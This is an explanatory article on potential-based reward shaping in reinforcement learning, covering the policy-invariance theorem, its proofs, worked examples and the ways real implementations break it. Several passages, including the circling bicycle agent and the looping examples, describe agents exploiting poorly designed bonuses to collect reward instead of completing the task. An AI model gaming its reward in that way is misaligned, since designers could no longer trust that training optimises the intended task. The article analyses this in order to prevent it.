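# Potential-based reward shaping: policy invariance in theory and behaviour change in practice

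## Rewards, added reward terms and the question of what caused a behaviour

Reinforcement learning trains a program, called an agent, by trial and error. The agent acts in an environment, receives a number called the reward after each act, and adjusts its behaviour to collect more reward over time. A simple reward for completing the task, such as 1 for reaching a goal and 0 for everything else, often comes too rarely for the agent to learn much from it, so designers add rewards for signs of progress. This practice is called reward shaping. Potential-based reward shaping is a restricted form of it in which the added rewards provably do not change the best possible behaviour in the task.

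An experiment with a simulated bicycle shows why one might want such a restriction. In *Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping*, Randløv and Alstrøm (1998) trained an agent to balance a bicycle and ride it to a goal, learning both together. In their first experiments, they rewarded the agent for driving towards the goal and did not punish it for driving away. The agent learned to ride in circles with a radius of 20 to 50 metres around its starting point. Klassen (2016), in the lecture slides *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, quotes their explanation: "Such behavior was actually rewarded by the reinforcement function". The agent earned the bonus on the part of each circle that took it nearer to the goal and was not penalised on the rest.

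### The basic terms

Klassen reduces the bicycle problem to a version small enough to work out by hand. Four positions lie in a row, with the goal beyond the fourth. Each move along the row gives a reward of -1, and the move from the fourth position into the goal gives 100.

The state is the agent's situation at a given moment, which in this problem is its position. An action is a choice open to the agent in a given state. Here the agent can move forward or, from the second position on, back. A policy is a rule that gives an action for each state, or a probability for each action if the rule is random. The reward is the number the agent receives after each move, either −1 or 100.

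The discount γ is a number from 0 to 1 that multiplies a reward once for each step of delay. Klassen's version has no discounting (γ = 1), but γ = 0.99 makes the example more informative. The return is the sum of all future rewards, each discounted for its delay. An agent that rides straight from the first position to the goal gets a return of −1 − 0.99 − 0.98 + 97.03, or about 94.06.

The value V of a state is the expected return from that state under a given policy. Under the policy "always forward", the four positions have values of 94.06, 96.02, 98 and 100. The action value Q of a state and an action is the expected return if the agent takes that action in that state and follows the policy afterwards. Going back from the second position gives a reward of −1 and puts the agent at the first, so its action value is −1 + 0.99 × 94.06, about 92.12. The advantage of an action is its Q minus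 the V of the state, which is how much better the action is than what the policy achieves there on average. Going back from the second position has an advantage of 92.12 − 96.02 = −3.90.

Nobody can compute these values exactly in a problem of realistic size, so many methods train a critic, a learned estimate of V (usually a neural network), alongside the policy. A policy is optimal if no other policy does better from any state. In the row of four positions, the optimal policy is "always forward". Other problems have several optimal policies, which is why theorists refer to a set of them.

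### How training changes a policy

Q-learning keeps an estimate of Q for every state and action and corrects one entry after each move. If the agent takes action a in state s, receives reward r and lands in state s′, the correction is

Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + η [ r + γ max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a) ]

where the maximum runs over the actions a′ available in s′, and η, the learning rate, sets how far to move. The bracket is the gap between what the move turned out to be worth, judged by the reward and the estimates for the next state, and what the table held before. The agent mostly takes the action with the highest estimate and now and then tries another at random. Randløv and Alstrøm used a version of a close relative called Sarsa. As Behboudian, Satsangi and colleagues (2020), in *Useful Policy Invariant Shaping from Arbitrary Advice*, set out, Sarsa puts the estimate for the action the agent actually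 takes next in the place of the maximum.

In the same row, every estimate again starts at 0, with η = 0.1. After one ride straight to the goal, the forward move has an estimate of 10 at the fourth position and −0.1 at the other three. After a second such ride, the estimate at the third position has risen to 0.8, while the first two have fallen to −0.19. The effect of the goal reward thus spreads back one position per ride. Until it reaches the second position, the untried backward move there, still at 0, has a higher estimate than the correct forward move. If every forward move along the row also receives a bonus of 3, the forward estimates at the first three positions are +0.2 each after a single ride, and the agent prefers to go forward everywhere. This is the help that designers hope for from a shaping term, and it comes long before any estimate is accurate.

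Policy-gradient methods adjust the policy directly. The policy is a function with adjustable parameters θ, such as the weights of a neural network, that gives a probability π(a | s) for each action. The method lets the current policy act for a while, estimates the advantage of each action taken, and shifts the parameters in the direction

advantage × ∇ log π(a | s)

that is, towards making the action more probable if its advantage was positive and less probable if it was negative. If the agent went forward from the second position and collected a return of 90 where the critic had predicted 80, the estimated advantage is +10 and forward becomes more likely there. Then the agent acts again with the changed policy. Proximal policy optimization, or PPO, is a widely used method of this family that limits how far the probabilities can move on one batch of experience. A variant common in language-model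 training does without the critic and compares each sampled answer with the others in its group.

Both procedures learn in small steps from whatever the agent happened to try. Q-learning reaches the optimal policy in the limit for finite problems, given unlimited exploration, but a real run has a limited budget and normally ends before the policy is optimal for the reward it was given.

### The parts of the training signal

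What drives these updates is seldom one reward. Written out in full, the signal for a step is

total = base reward + shaping term + auxiliary rewards + α × entropy − β × KL divergence

and many runs use only some of the parts.

The base reward defines the task, and people normally judge the result by it too. It includes the 100 for reaching the goal and the penalty for each move. For a language model, where the state is the prompt plus the text so far and an action is the next word or piece of a word, it could be a point for a correct final answer. *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes the usual arrangement, in which the agent trains on the sum of the base reward and an added term but is evaluated on the base reward alone. The difficulty comes from this mismatch between the training reward and the measure of performance.

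The shaping term is meant to guide learning towards the task. It is potential-based if it equals γΦ(next state) − Φ(current state), where Φ, the potential, is a function that gives each state a number. Klassen gives the four positions potentials of 0, 3, 6 and 9. Without discounting (γ = 1), a forward move then earns 3 extra and a backward move loses 3, so a round trip earns no extra reward overall. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999) proved in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations* that adding a term of this form leaves the set of optimal policies unchanged. They also traced some well-known "bugs" in shaping to rewards without this form.

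The bicycle bonus rewarded increases in Φ but did not penalise decreases. Khabibullaev and Dandekar (2026) analyse this kind of bonus in *Policy Invariance Is Not Learning Invariance*. Around any closed loop on which Φ varies, the bonus adds up to half the total absolute change in Φ, which is always positive. In their grid task, with γ = 0.99, an agent that moves back and forth forever between two neighbouring cells collects a discounted bonus of about 2.0, the same order of magnitude as the return for reaching the goal.

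Designers still often use unrestricted bonuses. According to *Benchmarking Potential Based Rewards*, a case study of a simulated running humanoid, most successful reinforcement learning in robotics has relied on simpler, direct shaping rewards without the invariance property.

Auxiliary terms reward a side property, such as a short answer, a required format or correct intermediate steps. The designer may want the property for its own sake or as a means to the task, so auxiliary rewards and shaping terms differ more in purpose than in form. Bonuses for visiting unfamiliar states are a borderline case. *Intrinsically-Motivated Reinforcement Learning* (2022) classifies them as reward shaping and warns that they may not be potential-based, and so may change the optimal policy.

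The entropy bonus rewards the agent for keeping its choices random. Entropy measures the spread of the policy's probabilities. It is 0 when the policy always chooses the same action and about 0.69 (in natural logarithms) when it chooses between two actions with equal probability. The weight α, called the temperature, scales the bonus. The bonus is meant to encourage exploration, since an agent that settles on one action too soon stops learning about the others.

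The KL penalty lowers the total reward as the policy moves away from a fixed earlier model, called the reference model. The Kullback–Leibler divergence is 0 when the two assign the same probabilities and grows as those probabilities become more different, and β sets the penalty's weight. In language-model training, the penalty keeps the model from drifting into odd text that happens to score well and helps preserve abilities that the reward does not measure. A base reward, shaping term or length reward normally depends on what the agent does and what follows. The entropy and KL terms depend on the policy's action probabilities, so the same action in the same state can bring a different total reward as the policy changes.

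### Three questions about an added term

People who ask whether an added reward term "changes the behaviour" may be asking any of three questions that need separate answers: whether the term changes the optimal policies, whether it changes the policy that training produces, or whether it caused a particular behaviour.

Whether a term changes the optimal policies depends on the task and the reward, so one can determine it without training an agent, though the answer is not always obvious. One example is the bonus of 3 for forward moves, with no penalty for going back. Without discounting, an agent that shuttles between the third and fourth positions gains 1 per round trip for ever, which eventually exceeds any single reward of 100. With γ = 0.999, riding up the row and then shuttling is worth about 504 from the first position, against about 106 for riding to the goal. With γ = 0.99, the figures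 are about 54 and 103, so riding to the goal is better again. A bonus that is not potential-based is therefore not guaranteed to preserve the optimal policies, but it may still do so. The invariance theorem addresses only whether the optimal policies change.

The policy that training produces also depends on the algorithm, the starting point, the length of the run and random sampling. In the Q-learning example, the bonus changed the agent's preferences after one ride, and would have done so whether or not it also changed the optimum. Two shaping terms with the same guarantee can also give different results. Khabibullaev and Dandekar trained PPO agents with potentials based on distance to the goal. On a grid with a line of lava, the agents learned faster than without shaping when the distance was measured along the open path, but showed no clear gain when it was measured straight through the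 lava. Conversely, a term may move the optimum to a policy so hard to find that no run of ordinary length gets near it.

Saying that a reward term caused a behaviour means that the behaviour would be absent, or rarer, without the term. Testing this requires a comparison. In the bicycle example, the bonus is a very plausible cause, because circling earned it and the agent circled. But an agent that had learned to balance and not yet to steer might also ride in circles. The direct test is to train again without the bonus, changing nothing else, over several random starts, and count the circles. Attributing a behaviour to the base reward is harder, because a run without it has no task, and any other terms in the sum remain possible causes.

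In Khabibullaev and Dandekar's experiments, a plausible explanation for a behaviour failed when they tested it. They held the environments, the PPO settings and the evaluation fixed and varied only the reward signal, with the entropy bonus set to zero. Some agents with a narrow field of view and the path-following potential got stuck in loops and never learned the task. One possible cause was that the shaping term rewarded standing still. The potential is negative away from the goal, so with γ below 1 the agent receives a small positive reward for every step on which it does not move. Over a full episode of 324 steps at the starting distance, this adds up to 3.24 before discounting, compared with about 0.1 in a successful episode of 20 steps and a goal reward of at most 1. With discounting, the gain nearly cancels over the whole episode, as the theorem requires, but PPO learns from single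 steps and short sums of them. Khabibullaev and Dandekar therefore shifted the potential upwards until standing still brought a small penalty instead. The agents still got stuck in loops, so the reward for standing still cannot be the whole explanation.

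## The proof that potential-based shaping keeps the optimal policies

The theorem of Ng, Harada and Russell concerns two versions of a task with the same states, actions, transition probabilities and discount γ. When the agent takes action a in state s and lands in s′, it receives a reward of R(s, a, s′) in the base version and R(s, a, s′) + F(s, a, s′) in the shaped version.

Under the sufficiency half of the theorem, if F(s, a, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) for some potential Φ, then the shaped and base versions have the same optimal policies. *Robusta* (2021), a paper on automated feature selection, states the necessity half in an appendix: if no such Φ exists, then for some transition probabilities and some base reward, no optimal policy of the shaped version is optimal in the base version. Neither half requires Φ to be a sensible measure of progress.

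### Subtracting the potential from the Bellman equation

Klassen sets out the proof of sufficiency in a few lines. It starts from the Bellman equation, which expresses the value of an action through the values of the actions that can follow it. If Q* is the action value when the agent behaves optimally afterwards, then

Q*(s, a) = E[ R(s, a, s′) + γ max Q*(s′, a′) ]

where E averages over the possible next states s′. Subtracting Φ(s) from both sides gives

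Q*(s, a) − Φ(s) = E[ R(s, a, s′) − Φ(s) + γ max Q*(s′, a′) ]

The next step adds γΦ(s′) inside the bracket and takes it away again. Φ(s′) is the same number whichever action a′ the agent chooses, so the copy with the minus sign can move inside the maximum:

Q*(s, a) − Φ(s) = E[ R(s, a, s′) + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) + γ max ( Q*(s′, a′) − Φ(s′) ) ]

The first three terms in the bracket are now the shaped reward, and the quantity Q* − Φ appears both on the left and inside the maximum. Q* − Φ therefore satisfies the Bellman equation of the shaped version. For γ below 1 and bounded rewards and potentials, that equation has only one bounded solution, so the optimal action values of the shaped version, Q′*, must be

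Q′*(s, a) = Q*(s, a) − Φ(s)

In any state, shaping lowers the value of every action by the same number, so the best actions stay the best. The original and shaped problems therefore have the same optimal policies, because a policy is optimal if and only if it uses only best actions.

The row of four positions with γ = 0.99 can be used to check this, with potentials of 0, 3, 6 and 9, and 0 at the goal. Without shaping, going forward from the second position is worth 96.02 and going back is worth 92.12. With shaping, the forward move has a reward of −1 + 0.99 × 6 − 3 = 1.94 and leads to a state now worth 92, so its value is 1.94 + 0.99 × 92 = 93.02. The value of the backward move is 89.12. Both values have fallen by 3, the potential of the second position, so the gap between them is still 3.90.

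### Adding up the shaping rewards along a path

There is another proof that does without the Bellman equation. Jenner, van Hoof and Gleave (2022), in *Calculus on MDPs*, add up the shaping rewards that an agent collects along one path. Over three steps, from s₀ to s₃, the discounted sum is

[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + γ²[γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)] = γ³Φ(s₃) − Φ(s₀)

Each potential in between appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so it cancels. After T steps the sum is γᵀΦ(s_T) − Φ(s₀). If γ is below 1 and Φ is bounded, the first term goes to zero as T grows, which leaves −Φ(s₀). (Episodes that end need a further condition on the potential of the final state.) The agent does not choose where it starts, so shaping changes the return of every policy from that start by the same amount. Jenner and colleagues compare this with potential energy in physics, where the energy needed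 to move an object between two points does not depend on the route.

An undiscounted example (γ = 1) shows how the cancellation removes the incentive to go in circles. An agent starts at A, can move back and forth between A and B at a cost of 1 per move, and can leave B for a goal that pays 100. As in the row of four positions, a one-way bonus of 3 (here for moving from A to B) makes the loop worth repeating, since A–B–A earns −1 + 3 − 1 = +1. Now suppose the designer uses potentials instead, with Φ(A) = 0, Φ(B) = 3 and 0 at the goal. The move to B still earns −1 + 3 = 2, but the move back earns −1 − 3 = −4, and the loop nets −2, which is what it costs under the base reward. The total return depends on how many loops the agent makes before it leaves:

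| Loops before leaving | Base reward alone | With the bonus of 3 | With the potentials |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 99 | 102 | 99 |
| 1 | 97 | 103 | 97 |
| 10 | 79 | 112 | 79 |
| 100 | −101 | 202 | −101 |

With the bonus, one more loop is always better than leaving, but the potentials preserve the best plan under the base reward, which is to leave at once.

In *Shaping*, a lecture at Brown University, Parr (2024) introduces the theorem through the idea that, without discounting, the shaping rewards around any cycle should sum to zero. With discounting, the sum need not be zero. Suppose γ = 0.9, Φ(A) = 0 and Φ(B) = −3. An agent that goes from B to A and back collects 3 − 2.43 = 0.57 in shaping rewards, and if it loops for ever it collects 3 in total. Any other policy that runs for ever from B also collects exactly 3, so the shaping rewards give looping no advantage. *A Unified Framework for Dynamic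 Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* likewise notes that single steps around a cycle can earn positive shaping rewards, but that the theorem rules out any gain from looping relative to the base reward.

### The same shift for every policy

The cancellation does not depend on the agent behaving well. As Klassen notes, the identity holds for any policy π, optimal or not:

V′(s) = V(s) − Φ(s) and Q′(s, a) = Q(s, a) − Φ(s)

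where V and Q are the values of π under the base reward and V′ and Q′ its values under the shaped reward. (The advantage Q − V therefore stays the same too, which matters for how policy-gradient methods learn.)

Shaping thus preserves the whole ranking of policies from a given state and the differences in value between them. If one policy is worth 80 from the starting state and another 75, and the potential there is 10, the shaped values are 70 and 65. A policy whose shaped value is within 2 of the best is also within 2 of the best under the base reward.

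This is more useful to someone with a limited training budget than the statement about optimal policies alone. If training stops early and leaves two candidate policies, comparing their expected shaped returns from the same starts shows which is better at the task and by how much. A bonus without the potential form doesn't guarantee this. In the table above, the policy that loops a hundred times scores 100 points more than the direct policy when the bonus is included, but 200 points less on the task itself. However, the identity only compares policies that already exist, and doesn't show how good a policy a shortened run will find.

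### Why no other added term is always safe

The necessity half of the proof uses the converse of the cancellation. Suppose that, from each state s, every endless path collects the same discounted total G(s) of an added term F. Taking one step and then continuing must give the same total, so G(s) = F(s, a, s′) + γG(s′). Setting Φ(s) = −G(s) gives F(s, a, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s), so F is potential-based. Any bounded term that is not potential-based must therefore have different totals along two paths from the same state.

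An opponent who can choose the environment can exploit that difference. Suppose the added rewards total 5 on the left path and 2 on the right path. The opponent builds an environment in which the agent must choose between these paths, and sets the base reward so that the right path earns 1 more. Going right is then optimal for the task, but under the shaped reward the left path earns 2 more. A potential-based term would have added the same total to both paths, so going right would have remained optimal.

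The environment in this argument is chosen so that the bonus changes the optimal policy. Ng, Harada and Russell write in their abstract that other transformations may yield suboptimal policies "unless further assumptions are made about the underlying MDP" (a Markov decision process, the formal description of a task by its states, actions, transition probabilities, discount and rewards). People sometimes read the necessity half of the proof as showing that every bonus without a potential is unsafe. *A Unified Framework* corrects this by explaining that no other form of bonus is guaranteed to be safe for all transition dynamics, but one may well be safe in a particular task. For example, the bonus of 3 in the row of four positions was safe at γ = 0.99.

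The theorem has to leave the base reward unspecified, as well as the environment. Adding a second copy of the base reward doubles every reward and does not change the optimal policies, even though the base reward is not usually potential-based. This does not contradict the theorem, because adding the same numbers to a different base reward could change the optimal policies.

The original proof allowed any state to lead to any other, so in a grid it would include environments where the agent jumps across the map. A designer can usually rule out such environments, but Jenner and colleagues show that a good deal of this knowledge does not help. They let the designer exclude certain transitions in advance, and require only what they call distinguishing actions, meaning that where a state can lead to two different next states, there are two different actions that could lead to them. Under this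 weaker condition, bounded potential-based terms are still the only added terms that preserve the optimal policies in every remaining environment and for every base reward. For example, knowing that the task is a grid, but not where the walls are, gives the designer no wider choice of universally safe terms.

### Changes of reward that are safe in one known environment

If the environment is fixed, a designer can choose from many more reward changes that keep the optimal policies. In *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022) work out which changes to a reward preserve which of its results. They focus mainly on reward learning, where an algorithm infers a reward from examples of behaviour or from people's preferences and often cannot tell several candidates apart. A designer can use the same mathematics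 to identify the changes that keep the optimal policies.

For the set of optimal policies, they give an exact condition. A new reward R₂ has the same optimal policies as R₁ if and only if there is a function Ψ on the states such that

E[ R₂(s, a, s′) + γΨ(s′) ] ≤ Ψ(s)

for every state and action, with equality for the actions that are optimal under R₁ and for no others. Ψ is then the optimal value function under the new reward. The condition fixes the expected reward of the optimal actions once someone has chosen Ψ, but the other actions can be worse by any amount. Potential-based shaping is the special case that takes Ψ = V* − Φ and keeps the gaps between actions as they were.

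Other objects that one can compute from a reward tolerate fewer changes:

| What must stay the same | Changes of reward that preserve it |
|---|---|
| Action values Q | Changes that keep the expected reward of every action in every state |
| Softmax policies at a fixed temperature | The same changes, and potential-based shaping |
| Preferences between gambles over whole trajectories | Potential-based shaping with equal potentials at all starting states, multiplication by a positive constant, and any change on transitions the agent can never reach |
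| The set of optimal policies | All changes that meet the condition on Ψ |

A softmax policy picks every action with some probability and favours those with higher values. In the second position of the row, with γ = 0.99 as before, going back is 3.90 worse than going forward, so a softmax policy with a temperature of 1 goes back about 2% of the time. Potential-based shaping leaves this probability unchanged. Two other changes also keep "always forward" optimal, but they alter how this imperfect agent behaves. Doubling all the rewards widens the gap to 7.80 and cuts the probability of going back to about 0.04%, while changing the reward for going back from −1 to −50 makes a backward move practically impossible.

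The softmax result of Skalse and colleagues also covers the policies that are optimal when the reward includes an entropy bonus. Adding a potential-based term to such a reward does not change the optimal policy, though the entropy bonus itself may.

The wider class is of limited use to designers, because checking the condition on Ψ requires knowing which actions are optimal, and training is normally meant to find that out. A designer may know this for part of a task, for example that driving off a cliff is never right, and can then add a penalty there without harm. For the rest, the potential form is attractive because the designer can verify it without solving the task.

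### What the set of optimal policies leaves open

If a task has several optimal policies, potential-based shaping keeps all of them optimal. On an open 5 × 5 grid with a reward of −1 per move, an agent can get from one corner to the opposite one by 70 different shortest routes. A potential that rises fastest along one wall leaves all 70 optimal, but it may well lead the agent to learn the route along that wall. The base reward explains why the agent takes a shortest route but not why it chooses that one. The shaping term could be the reason, even though training has reached an optimum and the guarantee holds.

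The theorem also doesn't describe how the agent behaves before it reaches an optimum. If the potential in the row of four positions equals the optimal value of each state, every forward move gives a reward of exactly 0 and going back from the second position gives −3.90, so the agent can see the right choice from the next reward alone. If the sign of the potential is reversed, going forward from the second position gives −2 and going back gives +1.90, so the immediate rewards favour the wrong move, although "always forward" is the optimal policy under both potentials.

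Parr warns that a terrible potential can slow convergence and waste exploration, but adds that the damage is limited because the optimal policy is unchanged. Wiewiora (2003) proved in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* that, for several algorithms, an agent with potential-based shaping makes the same updates as an unshaped agent whose Q estimates start at Φ instead of 0. The damage is therefore limited only if the run is long enough to undo a bad start, and a run that stops early may still reflect its starting estimates.

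## Conditions the proof needs, and what happens when they fail

The proof relies on potentials cancelling along a path. Shaping adds a state's potential when the agent enters the state and subtracts it when the agent leaves. A shaping term with the right formula can still break this cancellation, for example at the end of an episode or by using the wrong discount factor.

### The potential of the last state

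An agent never leaves the state in which an episode ends, so shaping never subtracts that state's potential. *Reward Shaping in Episodic Reinforcement Learning* (Grześ, 2017) shows that the return of an N-step episode therefore includes an extra γᴺΦ(s_N), which depends on where the agent ends up. Suppose γ = 1 and the starting potential is 0. Quitting gives a reward of 0 and ends in a state with a potential of 2, while finishing the task gives a reward of 1 and ends in a state with a potential of 0. With shaping, quitting is worth 2 and finishing is worth 1, so the agent quits. If both terminal states have a potential of 0, quitting is worth 0 and finishing is worth 1, as they are without shaping, so the agent finishes.

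Discounting offers little protection. In Grześ's example, one exit gives no reward and has a potential of 1000, and the other gives a reward of 100 and has a potential of 10. The shaped agent prefers the exit with no reward whenever γ is above 10/99, or about 0.1.

Ng, Harada and Russell left shaping rewards undefined for actions taken in a goal state, which is reasonable because the agent takes none there. But the goal's potential still affects the shaping reward for the move into the goal. Grześ had once proposed dropping the shaping reward on that last move, but he explains that this doesn't work because the same problem can arise one state earlier. Suppose the quitter passes through a waiting room with a potential of 2 on the way out. Without shaping on the last move, the agent keeps the 2 it received for entering the room. With a terminal potential of 0, the last move gives a shaping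 reward of 0 − 2 = −2, which cancels the earlier 2.

If the potential rises towards the goal, the step into the goal therefore carries the largest shaping penalty of the episode. This looks wrong, so a designer may be tempted to give the goal the highest potential instead, but a goal potential of 12 is equivalent to an extra reward of γ × 12 for ending there.

The deduction at the end can also make learning harder. Forbes, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Action-Dependent Optimality-Preserving Reward Shaping*, tested a method that is proven to keep the optimal policies. It adds an exploration bonus throughout the episode and subtracts the total on the last step. To offset discounting over an episode of N steps, the method divides the deduction by γ to the power N − 1. With γ = 0.99 and an episode of 1,000 steps, the deduction is about 23,000 times the discounted total of the bonuses. In Montezuma's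 Revenge, an Atari game with long episodes and very rare rewards, the agents trained this way never scored a point. This result comes from only one run of each version, but Forbes and colleagues traced the failure to the size of the deduction.

### Time limits

Many training runs cut episodes off after a fixed number of steps. Grześ treats the state at the cut-off as terminal, so its potential must be 0 in that episode, although the same state can keep its ordinary potential in episodes where the agent passes through it. Müller and Kudenko (2025) give the same rule in *Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*. The error from ignoring this rule shrinks as episodes get longer. With γ = 0.99, the error is about 37% of the final state's potential after 100 steps and 0.004% after 1,000.

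The rule fits tasks in which the return stops at the time limit. Other implementations use the limit only to reset the environment, and add the critic's estimate of what the agent would have earned afterwards. For these, setting the potential to zero at the cut-off is a mistake, because a critic trained on shaped rewards already gives a value that is lower by Φ. Take γ = 1, a starting potential of 0, and a cut-off in a state with a potential of 3 and a base value of 10. With the ordinary potential, the shaping rewards add up to 3 and the critic contributes 10 − 3 = 7, which gives the correct total of 10. With a zero potential, the shaping rewards add up to 0 and the total is 7, so the agent loses 3 because it was in a high-potential state at the cut-off.

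### A constant added to every reward

Adding a constant c to every reward leaves the optimal policy unchanged in a task that never ends, but can change it in an episodic task. Müller and Kudenko show that adding c is the same as shaping with the potential c/(γ − 1) in every state. In an episodic task, this includes the terminal states, where the potential should be 0. They point out that earlier work on constant shifts had missed this.

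For example, with γ = 0.9, adding 1 to every reward corresponds to a potential of −10 everywhere. Suppose an agent next to a goal worth 5 can either enter it or wait forever and receive nothing. With the added constant, entering is worth 6 and waiting is worth 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + … = 10, so the agent waits. Proper shaping would set the goal's potential to 0. Entering would then earn a shaping reward of 10 and be worth 15 in total, still 5 more than waiting. Subtracting 1 from every reward can instead make the agent end the episode early. If the only exit has a reward of −5, waiting is better under the base reward, but after the subtraction the exit is worth −6 and waiting is worth −10, so the agent exits.

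With γ = 1, no potential produces a constant reward, so adding one simply pays the agent by the step.

### A discount that does not match

Devlin and Kudenko (2012), in *Dynamic Potential-Based Reward Shaping*, state that the γ in the shaping term must be the discount the agent itself uses. A common slip is to pay the plain difference Φ(s′) − Φ(s) to an agent that discounts by γ. One can split this difference into two parts:

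Φ(s′) − Φ(s) = [γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)] + (1 − γ)Φ(s′)

The bracket is proper shaping. The rest is an extra reward of (1 − γ)Φ(s′) on every step. Adding up the discounted rewards over an endless path gives

−Φ(s₀) + (1 − γ) Σ γᵗ⁻¹Φ(s_t), with the sum over t = 1, 2, 3, …

The remainder after −Φ(s₀) is an extra reward at each step for being in a state with a high potential. Each of these rewards is only 1% of the state's potential when γ = 0.99, but they accumulate.

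Suppose an agent can either enter a goal worth 1 or move to a resting place with a potential of 2 and stay there. The start and the goal have potential 0, and γ = 0.99. Under the plain difference, the agent receives a shaping reward of 2 for moving to the resting place and 0 for each step it stays, so resting is worth 2 and beats the goal. Under the matched form, it receives 0.99 × 2 = 1.98 for the move and 1.98 − 2 = −0.02 for each further step. The discounted total of these later rewards is −1.98, so resting is worth exactly 0 and the agent goes to the goal.

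This mistake is easy to overlook because it often encourages useful behaviour. If the potential is minus the distance to the goal, the remainder is a small penalty for being far away, and most agents should hurry to the goal anyway. The mistake causes harm in tasks where the best route first leads away from the goal, or where the agent ought to wait. The simulated-humanoid case study *Benchmarking Potential Based Rewards* used a mismatched discount. When γ = 1, the remainder is zero and the two forms are the same.

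### Potentials that change during training

A potential need not stay fixed while the agent learns. Devlin and Kudenko prove that the guarantee survives if shaping uses the potential that each state has at the time the agent visits it:

F = γΦ(s′, t′) − Φ(s, t)

where t and t′ are the times of arrival in s and s′. The number credited on arrival is then the number deducted on departure. If the code looks up the potential again when the agent leaves, the two can differ. Say that arriving in state B pays 3, the potential of B then drops to 1, and leaving costs only 1. With γ = 1, the agent has made 2 from the visit.

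Devlin and Kudenko's proof does not require the potential to converge before the agent does, though some researchers had thought this necessary. They demonstrated the result with random potentials that never converged. Wiewiora's equivalence between shaping and initial value estimates no longer holds when the potential changes during learning, because an initial value cannot reflect later changes. A changing potential can therefore keep influencing exploration throughout training.

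Many agents also store past transitions and learn from them repeatedly, which makes it harder to use the same potential for a state on arrival and on departure. *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* distinguishes two ways of updating stored rewards. Replacing the arrival potential with a newer one while keeping the old departure potential breaks the cancellation. Recomputing both with the current potential gives valid shaping at that moment. But as the potential changes, the agent in effect learns from a sequence of differently shaped tasks, and the theorem doesn't cover how well that works.

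### Potentials that depend on the policy

A potential can also change because it is computed from the policy itself, for example when it is the probability that the current model assigns to the right answer. Each policy π then has its own potential Φ_π, and its shaped return is its base return minus Φ_π(s₀), so shaping can change which policy scores higher. A policy with a base return of 1 and a starting potential of 0.8 has a shaped return of 0.2, while a worse policy with a base return of 0.7 and a starting potential of 0.1 has a shaped return of 0.6.

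Policy-gradient training can avoid this if it treats the rewards as fixed numbers during each update, since the potential is then the same for every action being compared. The error returns if the gradient flows through the potential, or if someone uses shaped returns to choose among saved models.

When a language model writes a prediction and then revises it, the text is part of the state, so a fixed scoring rule can serve as a potential. But a reward for the improvement between the first and last prediction, as in a self-scored prediction reward, leaves out the step on which the model wrote the first one. A model whose predictions score 0.6 and then 0.9 receives 0.3, while a model whose first prediction scores 0.1 receives 0.8 for the same final answer. Proper shaping would start from a potential of 0 before the first prediction and return to 0 at the end, so both models would receive the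 same total shaping reward.

Potentials based on the agent's own value estimates need a separate proof, because every update to the estimates changes the potential and so the next reward. In *Bootstrapped Reward Shaping*, Adamczyk, Makarenko and colleagues (2025) set the potential to η times the agent's current estimate of a state's value. They prove that, with a finite table of states, learning converges and the best actions stay the best if η lies between −1 and (1 − γ)/(1 + γ). With γ = 0.99, the upper limit is about 0.005.

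In their experiments on 40 Atari games, the best overall setting was about η = 2, some 400 times that limit. The proof gives a sufficient condition, so convergence may well hold for larger η too. But the improvement in those games is an empirical result that the convergence proof does not cover.

### Potentials that depend on the action

Designers often want to give advice about actions ("turn left here") as well as states. Wiewiora and co-authors extended potentials to pairs of states and actions in 2003, with F = γΦ(s′, a′) − Φ(s, a). This shaping lowers the value of each action by its own potential. If two actions are worth 10 and 9 and have potentials of 3 and 0, the shaped values are 7 and 9, and a greedy agent picks the wrong one. The agent must add Φ(s, a) back when it chooses, which restores the values of 10 and 9.

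In 2015, Harutyunyan and co-authors proposed a way to turn any advice into a potential of this kind. As Behboudian and colleagues explain, the agent learns a second value function Φ, whose reward is the negative of the advice, and uses the differences between successive values of Φ as the shaping term. Once Φ is learned, these differences equal the advice on average. Harutyunyan and co-authors argued that the agent had to add back only the initial value of Φ, so no correction was needed if Φ started at 0.

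Behboudian and colleagues found the mistake in the proof. The values are shifted by the current Φ, so the initial Φ corrects them only at the first step. Their counterexample is a 2 × 2 grid with a reward of 1 for reaching the goal, γ = 0.3, and an "expert" who gives a reward of 1 for each move away from the goal. Once the shaping term delivers the advice in full, an agent next to the goal gets 1 for entering it directly, but 1 + 0 + 0.09 × 1 = 1.09 for stepping back, returning and then entering. In 50 runs, agents trained with the 2015 method did not converge to the optimal policy, and more exploration did not help.

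Adding back the current Φ restored the optimal policy, but the agents learned more slowly than they did without advice, even when the advice was good. With positive advice, Φ becomes more and more negative during training. The correction therefore subtracts more than the earlier shaping rewards added, which discourages the recommended actions.

### Fading the advice out

In Behboudian and colleagues' own solution, policy-invariant explicit shaping (PIES), the agent learns Q from the base reward only. When it acts greedily, it picks the action with the highest Q − ξΦ. The weight ξ starts at 1 and falls by 1/C after each episode until it reaches 0, after which the agent uses Q alone. PIES sped up learning with good advice on a 20 × 20 grid and a pole-balancing task, and it still found the optimum in the small grid with bad advice.

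However, they tuned C to each case. In the small grid, the best value was 5 for the bad advice and 50 for the good advice. A designer who does not know how good the advice is cannot choose C this way.

The guarantee here comes from the fading, not the potential, and assumes that enough training remains afterwards. Forbes and colleagues tried a version of PIES in Montezuma's Revenge that faded the weight of an exploration bonus to 0 by the middle of training. The agents did well at first, but their scores fell sharply as the fade neared its end and never recovered. Even after a successful fade, the advice may have determined which of several equally good policies the agent keeps.

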